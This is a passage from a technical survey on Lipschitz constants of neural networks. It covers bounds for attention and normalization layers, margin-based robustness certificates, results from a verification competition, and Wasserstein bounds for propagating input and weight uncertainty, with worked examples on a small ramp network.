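The normalisation layer has its own Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues describe RMSNorm as a projection onto the unit sphere. Their bound with R = 1 covers only the attention after this projection, although they suggest that it covers the normalisation too. Two tiny tokens that point in opposite directions can be arbitrarily close together, but the projection sends them to opposite points of the sphere. Software usually adds a small number to the variance to prevent division by zero. If this number is 10⁻⁵, the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation is at most about 316 times the largest gain.

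The Lipschitz constant of a normalization layer can be much lower over a small region than over the whole input space. If a token's length stays above m in the region, the constant of RMSNorm is at most √d/m times the largest gain. The same bound holds for LayerNorm if the token's length stays above m after its mean is subtracted.

### Measurements on trained transformers

Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian's 2-norm for single self-attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, two 12-layer language models with d = 768. They used power iteration to compute the norm on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For BERT and for a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew approximately as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so four times as many tokens raised it by a factor of about 1.4. The norm grew as √n on inputs built to make the layers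 sensitive. For BERT, the token vectors in these inputs were about as long as those from real text, but for the random GPT-2 they had to be much longer, with a length of 100 instead of about 28.

In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than √n. This is consistent with the ball bound, because longer passages also produced longer token vectors, so R changed with n. All these measurements are lower bounds on regional constants. Castin and colleagues tried to find steeper inputs by gradient ascent, but it worked poorly, so they constructed the sensitive inputs by hand.

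Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with the earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, for every head and layer of ViT-L with 196 tokens. Theirs was the lowest by a wide margin. Part of the advantage comes from comparing a bound at one input with a bound that must hold over an entire ball.

### From one layer to a whole transformer

A transformer adds each attention layer's output to that layer's input. Luo and colleagues show that if the layer has Lipschitz constant L, the sum has constant at most 1 + L. Multiplying these factors across layers can give a very large bound. If each of 12 attention layers had a constant of 10, far below the ball bounds in the example, the product would be 11¹², or about 3 × 10¹², before counting any other layers.

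One remedy is to divide each attention layer's output by its ball bound, which brings the layer's constant down to at most 1. Castin and colleagues consider this promising for vision transformers, where the number of tokens is fixed. A loose bound shrinks the output more than necessary. In the example with 100 tokens, the published formula gives a divisor of 3,468, although 1,110 is enough.

Another option is to change how the layer computes its scores. Kim and colleagues replace the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them, after multiplying both by the same learned matrix. They prove that this layer, with a small change to its output, has a finite global Lipschitz constant, and their bound in the 2-norm grows as √n log n. LipShiFT, a vision model designed for certification, removes attention and shifts features between positions instead.

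Yudin and colleagues keep standard attention but add a training penalty on the softmax term of their bound. They trained ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked it with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. With the penalty, accuracy under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, rose from 27.5% to 32.6%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. No sound method could certify correct answers for more than 3.6% of the test images at this distance, however tight its Lipschitz bound, because the model misclassified the rest either before or after the attack.

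## Certifying robustness with each kind of bound

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier assigns the same class to every input within some distance of x0. Any sound bound from the previous sections can provide one, but the certified distances differ widely.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a network outputs one score per class and predicts class c at x0. For each rival class j, the margin is

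m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The prediction stays c as long as every margin is positive. Let L_j be the base-point constant of the function m_j over the ball of radius e around x0. At any x in the ball, the margin differs from m_j(x0) by at most L_j‖x − x0‖, which is at most eL_j. The class therefore cannot change within the ball if

m_j(x0) > e · L_j for every rival class j.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first formal guarantees of this kind in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For each input, they derived a lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter the classifier's decision. They also proposed a training penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which improved robustness with little or no loss in prediction performance.

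Most methods bound the constant of the whole score vector, not of a margin. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama used a factor of √2 to convert such a bound into a certificate. The margin between classes c and j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 for class c, −1 for class j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2. So if L bounds the score vector's constant in the 2-norm, √2·L bounds the constant of every margin. Luo and colleagues state the certificate for a general p-norm, where the same argument gives a factor of 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for the 1-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm.

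The factor √2 is exact only when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the scores are x and x + 1, for example, the score vector has Lipschitz constant √2, so the converted bound is 2, but the margin never changes. To avoid this loss, one can subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row c and bound the Lipschitz constant of the resulting single-output network. This takes one calculation per rival class.

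### Four certified radii for one input

Suppose the ramp network separates two classes at the threshold f = 0.5. At x = −2 its output is 0, so the margin is 0.5. The output reaches 0.5 at x = −0.5, so the true safe radius is 1.5.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the certified radius of a classifier that uses only the sign of a function f as |f(x)|/K, where K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. Subtracting 0.5 from the ramp network's output gives a function whose sign determines the class.

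| Bound used at x0 = −2 | Value over radius r, for r up to 3 | Radius certified |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2 | 0.25 |
| Global constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regional constant | 0 for r ≤ 1, then 1 | 1 |
| Base-point constant | 0 for r ≤ 1, then (r − 1)/r | every radius below 1.5 |

A regional bound is sufficient for the certificate, but it also covers pairs of inputs that do not include x0, which the certificate does not need. Just beyond radius 1, the regional constant jumps to 1, although the output has barely changed from its value at −2.

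Regional bounds at several radii can recover the difference. Zhang and colleagues' formula bounds the change in output by the integral of the regional constants over radii from 0 to r, which is r − 1 here. This bound is below the margin for every radius below 1.5.

### Searching for the largest radius

The bound depends on the radius, and the radius depends on the bound. Let U_j(R) be a sound bound on the base-point constant of m_j over the ball of radius R, and let q(R) be the smallest of the ratios m_j(x0)/U_j(R). If q(R) is greater than R, the class cannot change anywhere in the ball. If it is not, the class still cannot change at any distance below q(R), because the bound holds throughout the ball. A failed test therefore also yields a certificate. The search takes these steps:

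1. Compute the margins at x0.
2. Set the lower end of the search to the radius that a global bound certifies, or to 0. Set the upper end to the distance of the nearest known input with a different class or, if there is none, to the largest radius of interest.
3. Take R halfway between the two ends and compute q(R).
4. If q(R) is greater than R, raise the lower end to R. Otherwise, reduce the upper end to R, and raise the lower end to q(R) if that is higher.
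5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the ends are close together. The class cannot change at any distance below the lower end.

On the ramp network, the global constant gives a lower end of 0.5. With an upper end of 3, the first test is at R = 1.75. The base-point constant there is 0.429, so q is 1.167. The test fails, but the lower end rises to q. The second test, at R = 1.458, succeeds, so two evaluations nearly triple the certified radius.

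If U_j never falls as R grows, the test changes from success to failure only once, and the search finds that point. Some computed bounds fluctuate with R, in which case every success is still valid but the search may miss a larger radius. An estimate such as CLEVER cannot replace U_j, because it can fall below the true constant.

With a global curvature bound no search is necessary. If M bounds how fast the Jacobian J of the margin changes, the condition becomes e‖J(x0)‖ + Me²/2 < m(x0). Solving the quadratic shows that the class is safe at every distance below

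(√(‖J(x0)‖² + 2M·m(x0)) − ‖J(x0)‖) / M.

### Why the margin and the Jacobian are not enough

A large margin at x0 does not show that the surrounding inputs are safe. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an input while its regional constant around that input is also arbitrarily large. This does not imply that the class changes nearby, because the function's steep change could increase the margin.

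A network can have a large margin and a zero Jacobian at x0 and still have an arbitrarily small safe radius. In the ramp network, replacing f(x) with f(1000(x + 2) − 2) keeps the output and slope at −2 equal to 0, but the class now changes only 0.0015 away. Multiplying the output and the threshold by 1,000 then raises the margin from 0.5 to 500 without moving the decision boundary. A certificate therefore also needs a bound that holds across the ball.

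Asante and colleagues compute the change in the network's scores between a training image and an altered copy, divided by the distance between the two images. If the copy lies within the ball, this ratio is a lower bound on the local constant. They use the ratio to choose which images to attack during training. Attacking only 20–30% of each batch gave robust accuracy comparable to or higher than the methods they compared against, but this accuracy was measured under attack, not certified.

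### Guarantees that need a regional constant

Some guarantees, such as a single certificate for many inputs, compare two inputs when neither is known in advance. Over the interval from −3.5 to −0.5, the ramp network's regional constant is 1. The certified radius for any input in the interval is therefore its margin divided by 1, as long as the ball stays inside the interval. At −0.9 the margin is 0.4, which gives a certified radius of 0.4, and this radius is exact. The base-point constant for −2 over the same interval is 1/3. Using it at −0.9 would give a radius of 1.2, which is too large. The regional bound is computed once for the whole interval, and each new input then needs only a forward pass and a division.

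A regional constant can also certify the pairwise stability of a controlled system. Let g(x) be the state that follows x. If g has regional constant ρ on a set the system never leaves, two runs that start a distance d apart are at most ρ^k · d apart after k steps. This is why engineers who learn a model of a dynamical system prefer functions with a constant of at most 1, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

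A base-point constant at an equilibrium limits only the distance between each run and the equilibrium. For example, the map g(x) = 2relu(x − 1), for states between −1.5 and 1.5, has an equilibrium at 0. The base-point constant there is 2/3, so every run approaches 0. But the states 1.2 and 1.4 move to 0.4 and 0.8, which doubles the distance between them, as the regional constant of 2 allows.

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. As a Lipschitz condition, it limits the difference between any two people's scores to a multiple of the distance between their records, where the distance reflects what is relevant to the decision. A base-point bound limits only the difference between each person's score and that of one reference person. If that bound is 0.2 and two nearly identical applicants are both at distance 5 from the reference, it allows their scores to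 differ by almost 2.

### Bounding the margin directly

To certify one input, a verifier can minimize each margin over the ball directly, without using a Lipschitz constant. With exact calculations, this is never worse than using the constant, because the largest drop in a margin within radius e is at most e times the base-point constant and can be smaller.

The certified distance can be too small because the steepest chord from the base point may end well inside the ball. If the ramp network's threshold is −0.1 and the base point is 3, the class never changes, because the output is never below 0. But the steepest chord from 3 ends at x = −1 and has slope 1/2, so the margin of 2.1 certifies only distances below 4.2. The constant also depends on increases in the margin, which can't change the class. If the margin is 1 at x = 0, rises with slope 3 to the right and falls with slope 1 to the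 left, the class is safe up to distance 1, but the constant of 3 certifies only distances below 1/3.

Practical verifiers use relaxations, so the exact comparison does not show which approach is tighter on a given network. A direct verifier has an advantage because it relaxes only the forward pass, while a bound on the Jacobian must also relax the backward pass. For the ramp network at −2, plain interval propagation limits the output to r − 1 for radii between 1 and 3, which certifies every radius below 1.5.

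The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on the same problems with equally priced hardware. For each problem, a verifier tries to prove that a property holds or to find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points and Vibecheck second with 2,278.6, both well ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. The best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics cards with branching.

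| Problems | Number | Tool | Proved | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | Vibecheck | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | α,β-CROWN | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Classifiers trained for certification | 60 | α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, about the depth that Shi and colleagues said their Lipschitz method could not handle. The designers had removed the images that plain linear bound propagation could already prove, so the tools would solve a larger share of typical images than of these. In the VGG-16 problems, the number of pixels that can change ranges from one to all of them.

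The last row of the table comes from six image classifiers whose training made them easier to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 test cases undecided. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified correct answers on 66.0% of test images for the best CIFAR-10 network, whose ordinary accuracy was 83.5%. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.5%.

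Direct verification also works on small vision transformers, whose attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 such problems, which used networks with two or three layers and changes of 1/255 per pixel. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known violations, so this test would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. Software can be unsound even when its method is sound, and in the main track Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer for 8 of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN.

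### Training networks for a tight global bound

One alternative to analysing a finished network is to train the network so that an easily computed global bound is close to the true constant. A certificate then takes only one forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such designs.

Kuang and colleagues argue that even the norm-product bound can serve this purpose. Part of its looseness comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layers' norms but not the function. For a three-layer MNIST network, a search over these scalings lowered the norm-product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer semidefinite method, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling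 cannot lower the ramp network's bound, because scaling its two neurons by a and b gives a product of √(a² + b²) · √(1/a² + 1/b²), which is never below the original value of 2.

The looseness that remains on the ramp network comes from its biases, which determine where each neuron switches on. To remove this source of looseness, Kuang and colleagues replace ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each pre-activation. As the pre-activation changes, this pair moves around a circle at a constant rate, so the layer neither flattens out nor amplifies a small change. The next layer's weights can shift the waves sideways, which makes hidden biases unnecessary. During training, Kuang and colleagues add a multiple of the norm-product bound to the loss and adjust the multiple until the bound meets its target.

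They compared this method with four existing designs on MNIST, at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. It had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten. At a bound of 100, its loss was 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Sandwich, the best of the four. At the three tightest bounds, another existing design had a lower loss. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound, so the differences in loss hardly affected it.

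The difference in loss between the two methods also has little effect on certified radii. An image with a small cross-entropy loss ℓ has a margin of at least about ln(1/ℓ). At a bound of 100, the two average losses give margins of 18.6 and 17.7. Dividing these by 100√2 gives radii of 0.131 and 0.125, a difference of 5%. The target bound affects the radius much more. At a bound of 10, the new method's loss of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ implies a margin of 7.5 and a radius of 0.53. These radii are rough conversions from average training losses, not measured certified accuracies.

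The gain was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. With the constant limited to 1 in a learned norm, the new method's training error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other designs improved on principal component analysis by more than a fraction of a percent.

### Current accuracy of networks with constant 1

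The largest certified classifiers use layers that cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, builds its layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. It moves features between neighbouring image positions instead of using convolutions, and its activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged. Every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, so the norm-product bound is 1 at any depth.

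Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. These are LipNeXt's results in the 2-norm:

| Dataset and number of weights | Accuracy without changes | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
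| CIFAR-100, 512 million, with generated training images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given | not given |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for larger changes, had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz-based method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 73.2% is also higher than the 60.7% that Huang and colleagues reached in 2021 by training with local bounds, though LipNeXt is a different and very large network.

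These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

The 2-norm figures must be converted before they can be compared with the verification results for changes per pixel. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 is a change of 2-norm length 111/255, so a 2-norm certificate of that radius would cover every change of up to 2/255 per pixel. LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, while direct verification certified 66.0% at 2/255 per pixel. Networks trained and verified for the per-pixel norm do better in that norm, even though extra training images raised LipNeXt's figure.

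### What local bounds still add

When an existing network can't be retrained to have a tight global bound, its norm product is usually far too large, and a local bound may be the only Lipschitz bound small enough to certify anything. Local bounds work best at small radii because they loosen as the region grows.

Local bounds can also help when the global bound is tight. The ramp network's global constant is 1, but even a method that finds it exactly certifies a radius of only 0.5 at −2, a third of the true safe radius. A global bound can also certify too small a radius for a network built to have constant 1, because the network may be much flatter around a particular input than at its steepest point. Running a local method on the images that narrowly fail the global test could raise certified accuracy without retraining.

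A bound on a local constant is more reusable than a direct verifier's answer, which applies to one decision rule and one radius. If U bounds the output's base-point constant over radius R, the output changes by at most Ut at every distance t up to R, wherever the threshold lies. If an operator later moves the ramp network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the bound still holds, and only the division by U has to be redone. For a network that predicts a quantity such as temperature from a sensor of known accuracy, U also limits how much the sensor's error can change the prediction.

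To check a pairwise property, a direct verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, whereas a regional bound covers every pair of points in its region with a single number. The competition's earlier specification language could not express properties that apply one network to several inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove this limitation, so the competition can begin to include such properties.

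## Analysing random inputs and random weights

A robustness certificate has to hold for every input in a ball, because an attacker can choose any of them. But sensor noise and measurement errors follow a probability distribution, so knowing how widely the output spreads can be enough. A single base-point constant bounds this spread around one input, but comparing two arbitrary distributions requires a regional constant.

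### Variance around one input

Let Z be a random input whose values all lie in a set X, and let x0 be the base point. For every value of Z, the output differs from f(x0) by at most L(x0, X)‖Z − x0‖. Squaring both sides and averaging over Z, written E, gives

E‖f(Z) − f(x0)‖² ≤ L(x0, X)² · E‖Z − x0‖².

The variance of f(Z) is its mean squared distance from its own mean. The mean squared distance from any other fixed point, including f(x0), is at least as large, so

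Var f(Z) ≤ L(x0, X)² · E‖Z − x0‖².

The variance of a vector here means the sum of the variances of its entries. If x0 is the mean of Z, the last factor is the variance of the input.

Suppose the ramp network receives a Gaussian input with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A Gaussian can take any value, so X has to be the whole real line. The base-point constant over this set is 0.5, so the variance of the output is at most 0.25. The global constant of 1 gives a bound of 1. The true variance is only 0.0057, because the output is constant for inputs above 1 and the input falls below 1 just 2.3% of the time.

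Base-point constants at several radii give a much tighter bound on the variance. If Z lies at distance r from x0, the output differs from f(x0) by at most r times the base-point constant over the ball of radius r. On the ramp network around 3, this product is 0 for r ≤ 2 and r − 2 for 2 ≤ r ≤ 4. Averaging its square over the Gaussian gives 0.0115, about twice the true variance. One can also compute the constant for only a few balls and, for each input, use the constant of the smallest ball that contains it.

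### Splitting off the tail

The set X must contain every possible value of Z. On the ramp network, the base-point constant around 3 over radius 2 is 0, so ignoring inputs outside that ball would wrongly give a variance of 0. The error can be arbitrarily large if the network is steep outside the ball.

When only a ball of radius R has been analysed, the inputs outside it need a separate bound. A global constant L provides one:

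Var f(Z) ≤ L(x0, B_R)² · (inside part of E‖Z − x0‖²) + L² · (outside part).

For the Gaussian around 3 with R = 2.5, the inside part is 0.90 and the outside part is 0.10. The base-point constant over the ball is 0.2, so the bound is 0.04 · 0.90 + 1 · 0.10 = 0.136. This is lower than the 0.25 from a single constant over the whole line. Replacing the global constant with the norm-product bound of 2 gives 0.436, almost all of it from the tail.

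A known output range often bounds the tail better than a global Lipschitz constant does. The ramp network's output never differs from f(3) = 2 by more than 2, and the input lies outside the ball with probability 1.24%. The tail therefore contributes at most 2² · 0.0124 = 0.050, and the total is at most 0.086. Classifiers that output probabilities automatically have a known range.

Without information about the tail, the constant over the ball still bounds the output with high probability. The input is within 2.5 of 3 with probability 98.8%, and whenever it is, the output is within 0.5 of 2.

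### Gaussian noise in many dimensions

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a classical theorem, bounds the variance using the average steepness of the function. For a network with one output and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every input coordinate,

Var f(Z) ≤ s² · E‖J(Z)‖².

The ramp network has slope 1 between −1 and 1. An input drawn from the Gaussian around 3 falls in that interval with probability 0.0227, so the bound on the variance is 0.0227.

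| Bound on the output variance, for a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Global constant | 1 |
| Base-point constant over the whole line | 0.25 |
| Base-point constant within 2.5, global constant outside | 0.136 |
| Base-point constant within 2.5, output range outside | 0.086 |
| Gaussian Poincaré inequality | 0.0227 |
| Base-point constants at every radius | 0.0115 |
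| True variance | 0.0057 |

The Poincaré inequality has a large advantage when the input has many dimensions. The base-point bound depends on the mean squared length of the noise, which is ds² in d dimensions, while the Poincaré bound has no factor of d. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and s = 0.01, the noise has a typical length of 0.55. The standard deviation of the output is then at most 0.55 · L0 using a base-point constant L0, or 0.01 · L using a global constant L. The base-point bound is tighter only if L0 is less than L/55.

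The factor of d is unavoidable if only the base-point constant is known. For example, the function that equals L0‖x‖ when the first coordinate of x is positive and −L0‖x‖ otherwise has a base-point constant of L0 at zero. For Gaussian noise around zero, its mean is 0 and its variance is L0² · ds². The function jumps where the first coordinate is zero, so its regional constant is infinite, but a continuous function with a very steep slope there behaves almost identically.

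The same example shows why Gaussian concentration needs a constant for all pairs. This theorem limits how often a function with global constant L strays from its mean:

P(|f(Z) − E f(Z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2L²s²)).

With L = s = 1, the chance of a deviation of at least 5 is at most 7 in a million. In 100 dimensions, the function above with L0 = 1 is almost always about 10 away from its mean. Using its base-point constant as L would therefore give a false result.

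A regional constant over a ball is enough for concentration if the tail is split off. Let g(x) be the output of f at the point of the ball nearest to x. Moving two inputs to their nearest points in a ball never increases the distance between them in the 2-norm, so g has the constant L(B_R) over the whole space. It also equals f inside the ball. The probability that f(Z) differs from the mean of g(Z) by at least t is therefore at most

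2e^(−t²/(2L(B_R)²s²)) + P(Z outside B_R).

For the CIFAR-10 example, a ball of radius 0.6 misses fewer than 3 in 100,000 noisy images, so the second term is tiny.

The Poincaré inequality can also use regional Lipschitz constants. A region with probability p and constant L1 contributes at most p · L1² to the average squared norm of the Jacobian. Sampling the Jacobian is easier but gives only a statistical estimate of this average.

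### Comparing two input distributions

A network's inputs may change in distribution, for example when a new camera replaces an old one. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For distributions P and Q and a number ρ ≥ 1, it is

W_ρ(P, Q) = (inf E‖Z − Z′‖^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The infimum is over all joint distributions of Z and Z′ in which Z has distribution P and Z′ has distribution Q. Each joint distribution is a plan for moving the probability from P to Q, and the best plan has the lowest average cost.

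Let f(P) denote the distribution of the network's output when its input has distribution P. Applying f to both members of each pair in the best plan shows that, if P and Q lie in X,

W_ρ(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ L(X) · W_ρ(P, Q).

The plan can pair any two inputs, so the constant has to be regional. On the ramp network with base point 3 and radius 2.5, let P always give the input 0.5 and Q always give 0.9. The inputs are 0.4 apart, as are the outputs, 1.5 and 1.9. Multiplying the input distance by the base-point constant of 0.2 would give a bound of 0.08, which is too small.

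If Q always gives x0, every pair contains the base point, so L(x0, X) is enough. The variance bound follows from the resulting inequality with ρ = 2.

### Replacing a distribution by a few points

We usually can't calculate a network's exact output distribution, but we can run the network on a short list of inputs. We divide the input space into cells R_1, …, R_N and choose a centre c_k for each. The approximation Q puts each cell's whole probability at its centre, so running the network on the centres gives f(Q) exactly.

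To bound the error, pair each input with the centre of its cell. One member of every pair is a centre, so each cell needs only one base-point constant:

W_ρ(f(P), f(Q))^ρ ≤ Σ_k L(c_k, R_k)^ρ · (the part of E‖Z − c_k‖^ρ from cell R_k).

Suppose the ramp network's input is uniform between −3.5 and −0.5, and we replace it with the single centre −2. The input's root mean square distance from the centre is 3/√12 = 0.866.

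| Constant used for the cell | Bound on the 2-Wasserstein error |
|---|---|
| Regional constant, 1 | 0.866 |
| Base-point constant, 1/3 | 0.289 |
| True error | 0.118 |

Dividing the cell at −1, where the first neuron switches on, removes most of the remaining looseness in the error bound. The output is constant on the left part, so that part contributes no error. The slope is 1 on the right part, and with a centre there at −0.75, the total bound falls to 0.059, which equals the true error.

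Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, use a more general version of this bound. For each centre, they find numbers α_k and β_k such that

‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖^ρ ≤ α_k‖x − c_k‖^ρ + β_k.

With β_k = 0, the ρ-th root of α_k bounds the base-point constant. The offset β_k helps when f is bounded, because it can cover large changes in the output without a large slope. In the paper's example, the sigmoid's base-point constant at 5 over the whole line is about 0.13, while its global constant is 0.25. With ρ = 2 and an offset of 0.4, a slope of 0.09 is enough.

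If the input distribution is known exactly, the inequality only has to hold within each cell. Figueiredo and colleagues also treat a distribution known only to lie within Wasserstein distance θ of P. Probability may then have moved from one cell to another, so the inequality for each centre has to hold over the whole input space. The error is at most

(α_max(θ + θ_d)^ρ + Σ_k p_k β_k)^(1/ρ),

where α_max is the largest α_k, p_k is the probability of cell k under P, and θ_d is the error from moving P's inputs to the centres. Base-point constants are still enough here because all the probability of the approximation sits on known points.

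For the uniform input and the centre −2, the base-point constant over the whole line is 2/3, so the error is at most (2/3)(θ + 0.866). As θ tends to 0, this bound tends to 0.577, but the bound for an exactly known distribution is 0.289. Figueiredo and colleagues note that such a gap occurs in general.

### Measured gains over a global constant

Figueiredo and colleagues apply the method repeatedly to systems whose next state depends on the current state and random noise. After each step, they replace the distribution with a new set of centres and add the resulting error to the uncertainty they carry forward.

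They compute the coefficients with linear bound propagation. For each part of the input space, this gives matrices A and B such that every entry of f(x) − f(c) lies between the corresponding entries of A(x − c) and B(x − c). Their formula takes the larger of ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ as the slope, which can be too small for a function with several outputs. For example, suppose f(x) = (x, −x) for x ≥ 0, and c = 0. The columns A = (0, −1) and B = (1, 0) give valid bounds and both have norm 1, but the output changes √2 times as much as the input. In the 2-norm, √(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is always large enough. The formula for the offsets has the same problem, so the published figures are guarantees only if the software corrects for it.

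The table compares their bounds on the 2-Wasserstein error with the bounds from a global constant. The last column gives an estimate of the true error from 500,000 samples. Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

| System | Steps | Global constant | Coefficients for each centre | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network layer, 3 dimensions | 1 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.012 |
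| Neural network layer, 3 dimensions | 50 | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Mountain Car | 10 | 99.0 | 3.00 | 0.076 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Four connected water tanks (linear) | 50 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

For the neural network layer, the coefficients for each centre reduce the bound by a factor of 1.7 after one step and 2.2 after 50. The very large gain on Mountain Car comes mainly from the offsets, which account for the limited range of the car's state, whereas the global bound roughly doubles at every step. For the linear system, local analysis gains nothing because the slope is the same everywhere. Even the better bounds are 6 to 47 times the sampled error after 50 steps.

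The number of centres is the main limit on this approach. For a simple function that is linear within a bounded range, 100 well-placed centres gave an error bound of 0.028 in one dimension and 0.41 in four. With 1,000 centres in four dimensions, the bound was 0.21, compared with 0.62 for a uniform grid. The largest test had 10 dimensions, far fewer than an image has.

Closed-form base-point bounds could also supply the coefficients. If a cell lies within distance ε of its centre, one run of Avant and Morgansen's algorithm at that centre gives a valid slope for the cell. But the outermost cells of a Gaussian extend to infinity, and at an infinite radius the algorithm uses the norms of nearly whole weight matrices. Those cells need an output range or another treatment of the tail.

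### Networks with random weights at a known input

The same construction applies to networks whose weights are random. A Bayesian neural network, for example, represents uncertainty with a distribution over weights, so even a fixed input produces a random output. In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) approximate this output by a mixture of Gaussians and bound the error.

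Gaussian weights turn a known input into a Gaussian pre-activation. The method replaces this distribution with a set of centres and applies the activation function to them. The next layer's Gaussian weights turn each resulting point into a Gaussian, and these Gaussians form a mixture. If the mixture has too many components, the method merges some of them before continuing.

Each replacement or merger adds an error, and each layer can enlarge the errors from earlier layers. If e_k is the error bound before layer k's activation and a_k the error added by merging and replacing there, then

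e_(k+1) = K_k(e_k + a_k).

The factor K_k is the activation's Lipschitz constant times the root mean square of the next weight matrix's norm. The bound multiplies these factors across layers, so it has the same weakness as a norm product. Adams and colleagues prove that enough centres and mixture components can make the total error as small as desired, but a deeper network needs more of them.

They also give a tighter option, which replaces the activation's global constant with its regional constant over each cell. A base-point constant would be enough, since every pair contains a centre, and for a tanh neuron it can be less than half the regional constant. Either version requires a separate calculation for every cell. With a single constant, the method can instead place the centres on a grid and add up the coordinate errors, which is much faster.

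The guarantee covers the joint distribution of the outputs at a finite list of inputs, not at every input in a region. The error bound grows with the number of inputs when their outputs are weakly correlated.

### Random pairs of inputs

Mangal and colleagues ask how often a Lipschitz inequality holds when both inputs are random. A network has probabilistic Lipschitzness with constant k if, for two independent inputs Z and Z′ drawn from the same distribution,

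P(‖f(Z) − f(Z′)‖ ≤ k‖Z − Z′‖, given that ‖Z − Z′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

The condition on distance limits the property to pairs of similar inputs. The property can still hold if a small set of unusual inputs violates the inequality, so a network can have the property with a k below its global Lipschitz constant.

To describe realistic images, they use a generator, a network that turns a vector of Gaussian random numbers into an image. Their algorithm, PROLIP, starts with a box of these vectors:

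1. Pass the box through the generator with interval propagation, which gives a box of images.
2. Bound the classifier's regional constant over the box of images, using intervals for the entries of its Jacobian.
3. Calculate the length of the image box's diagonal, which limits the distance between any two images in it.
4. Calculate the probability that two independent vectors both fall in the original box. If the box has probability p, this is p².

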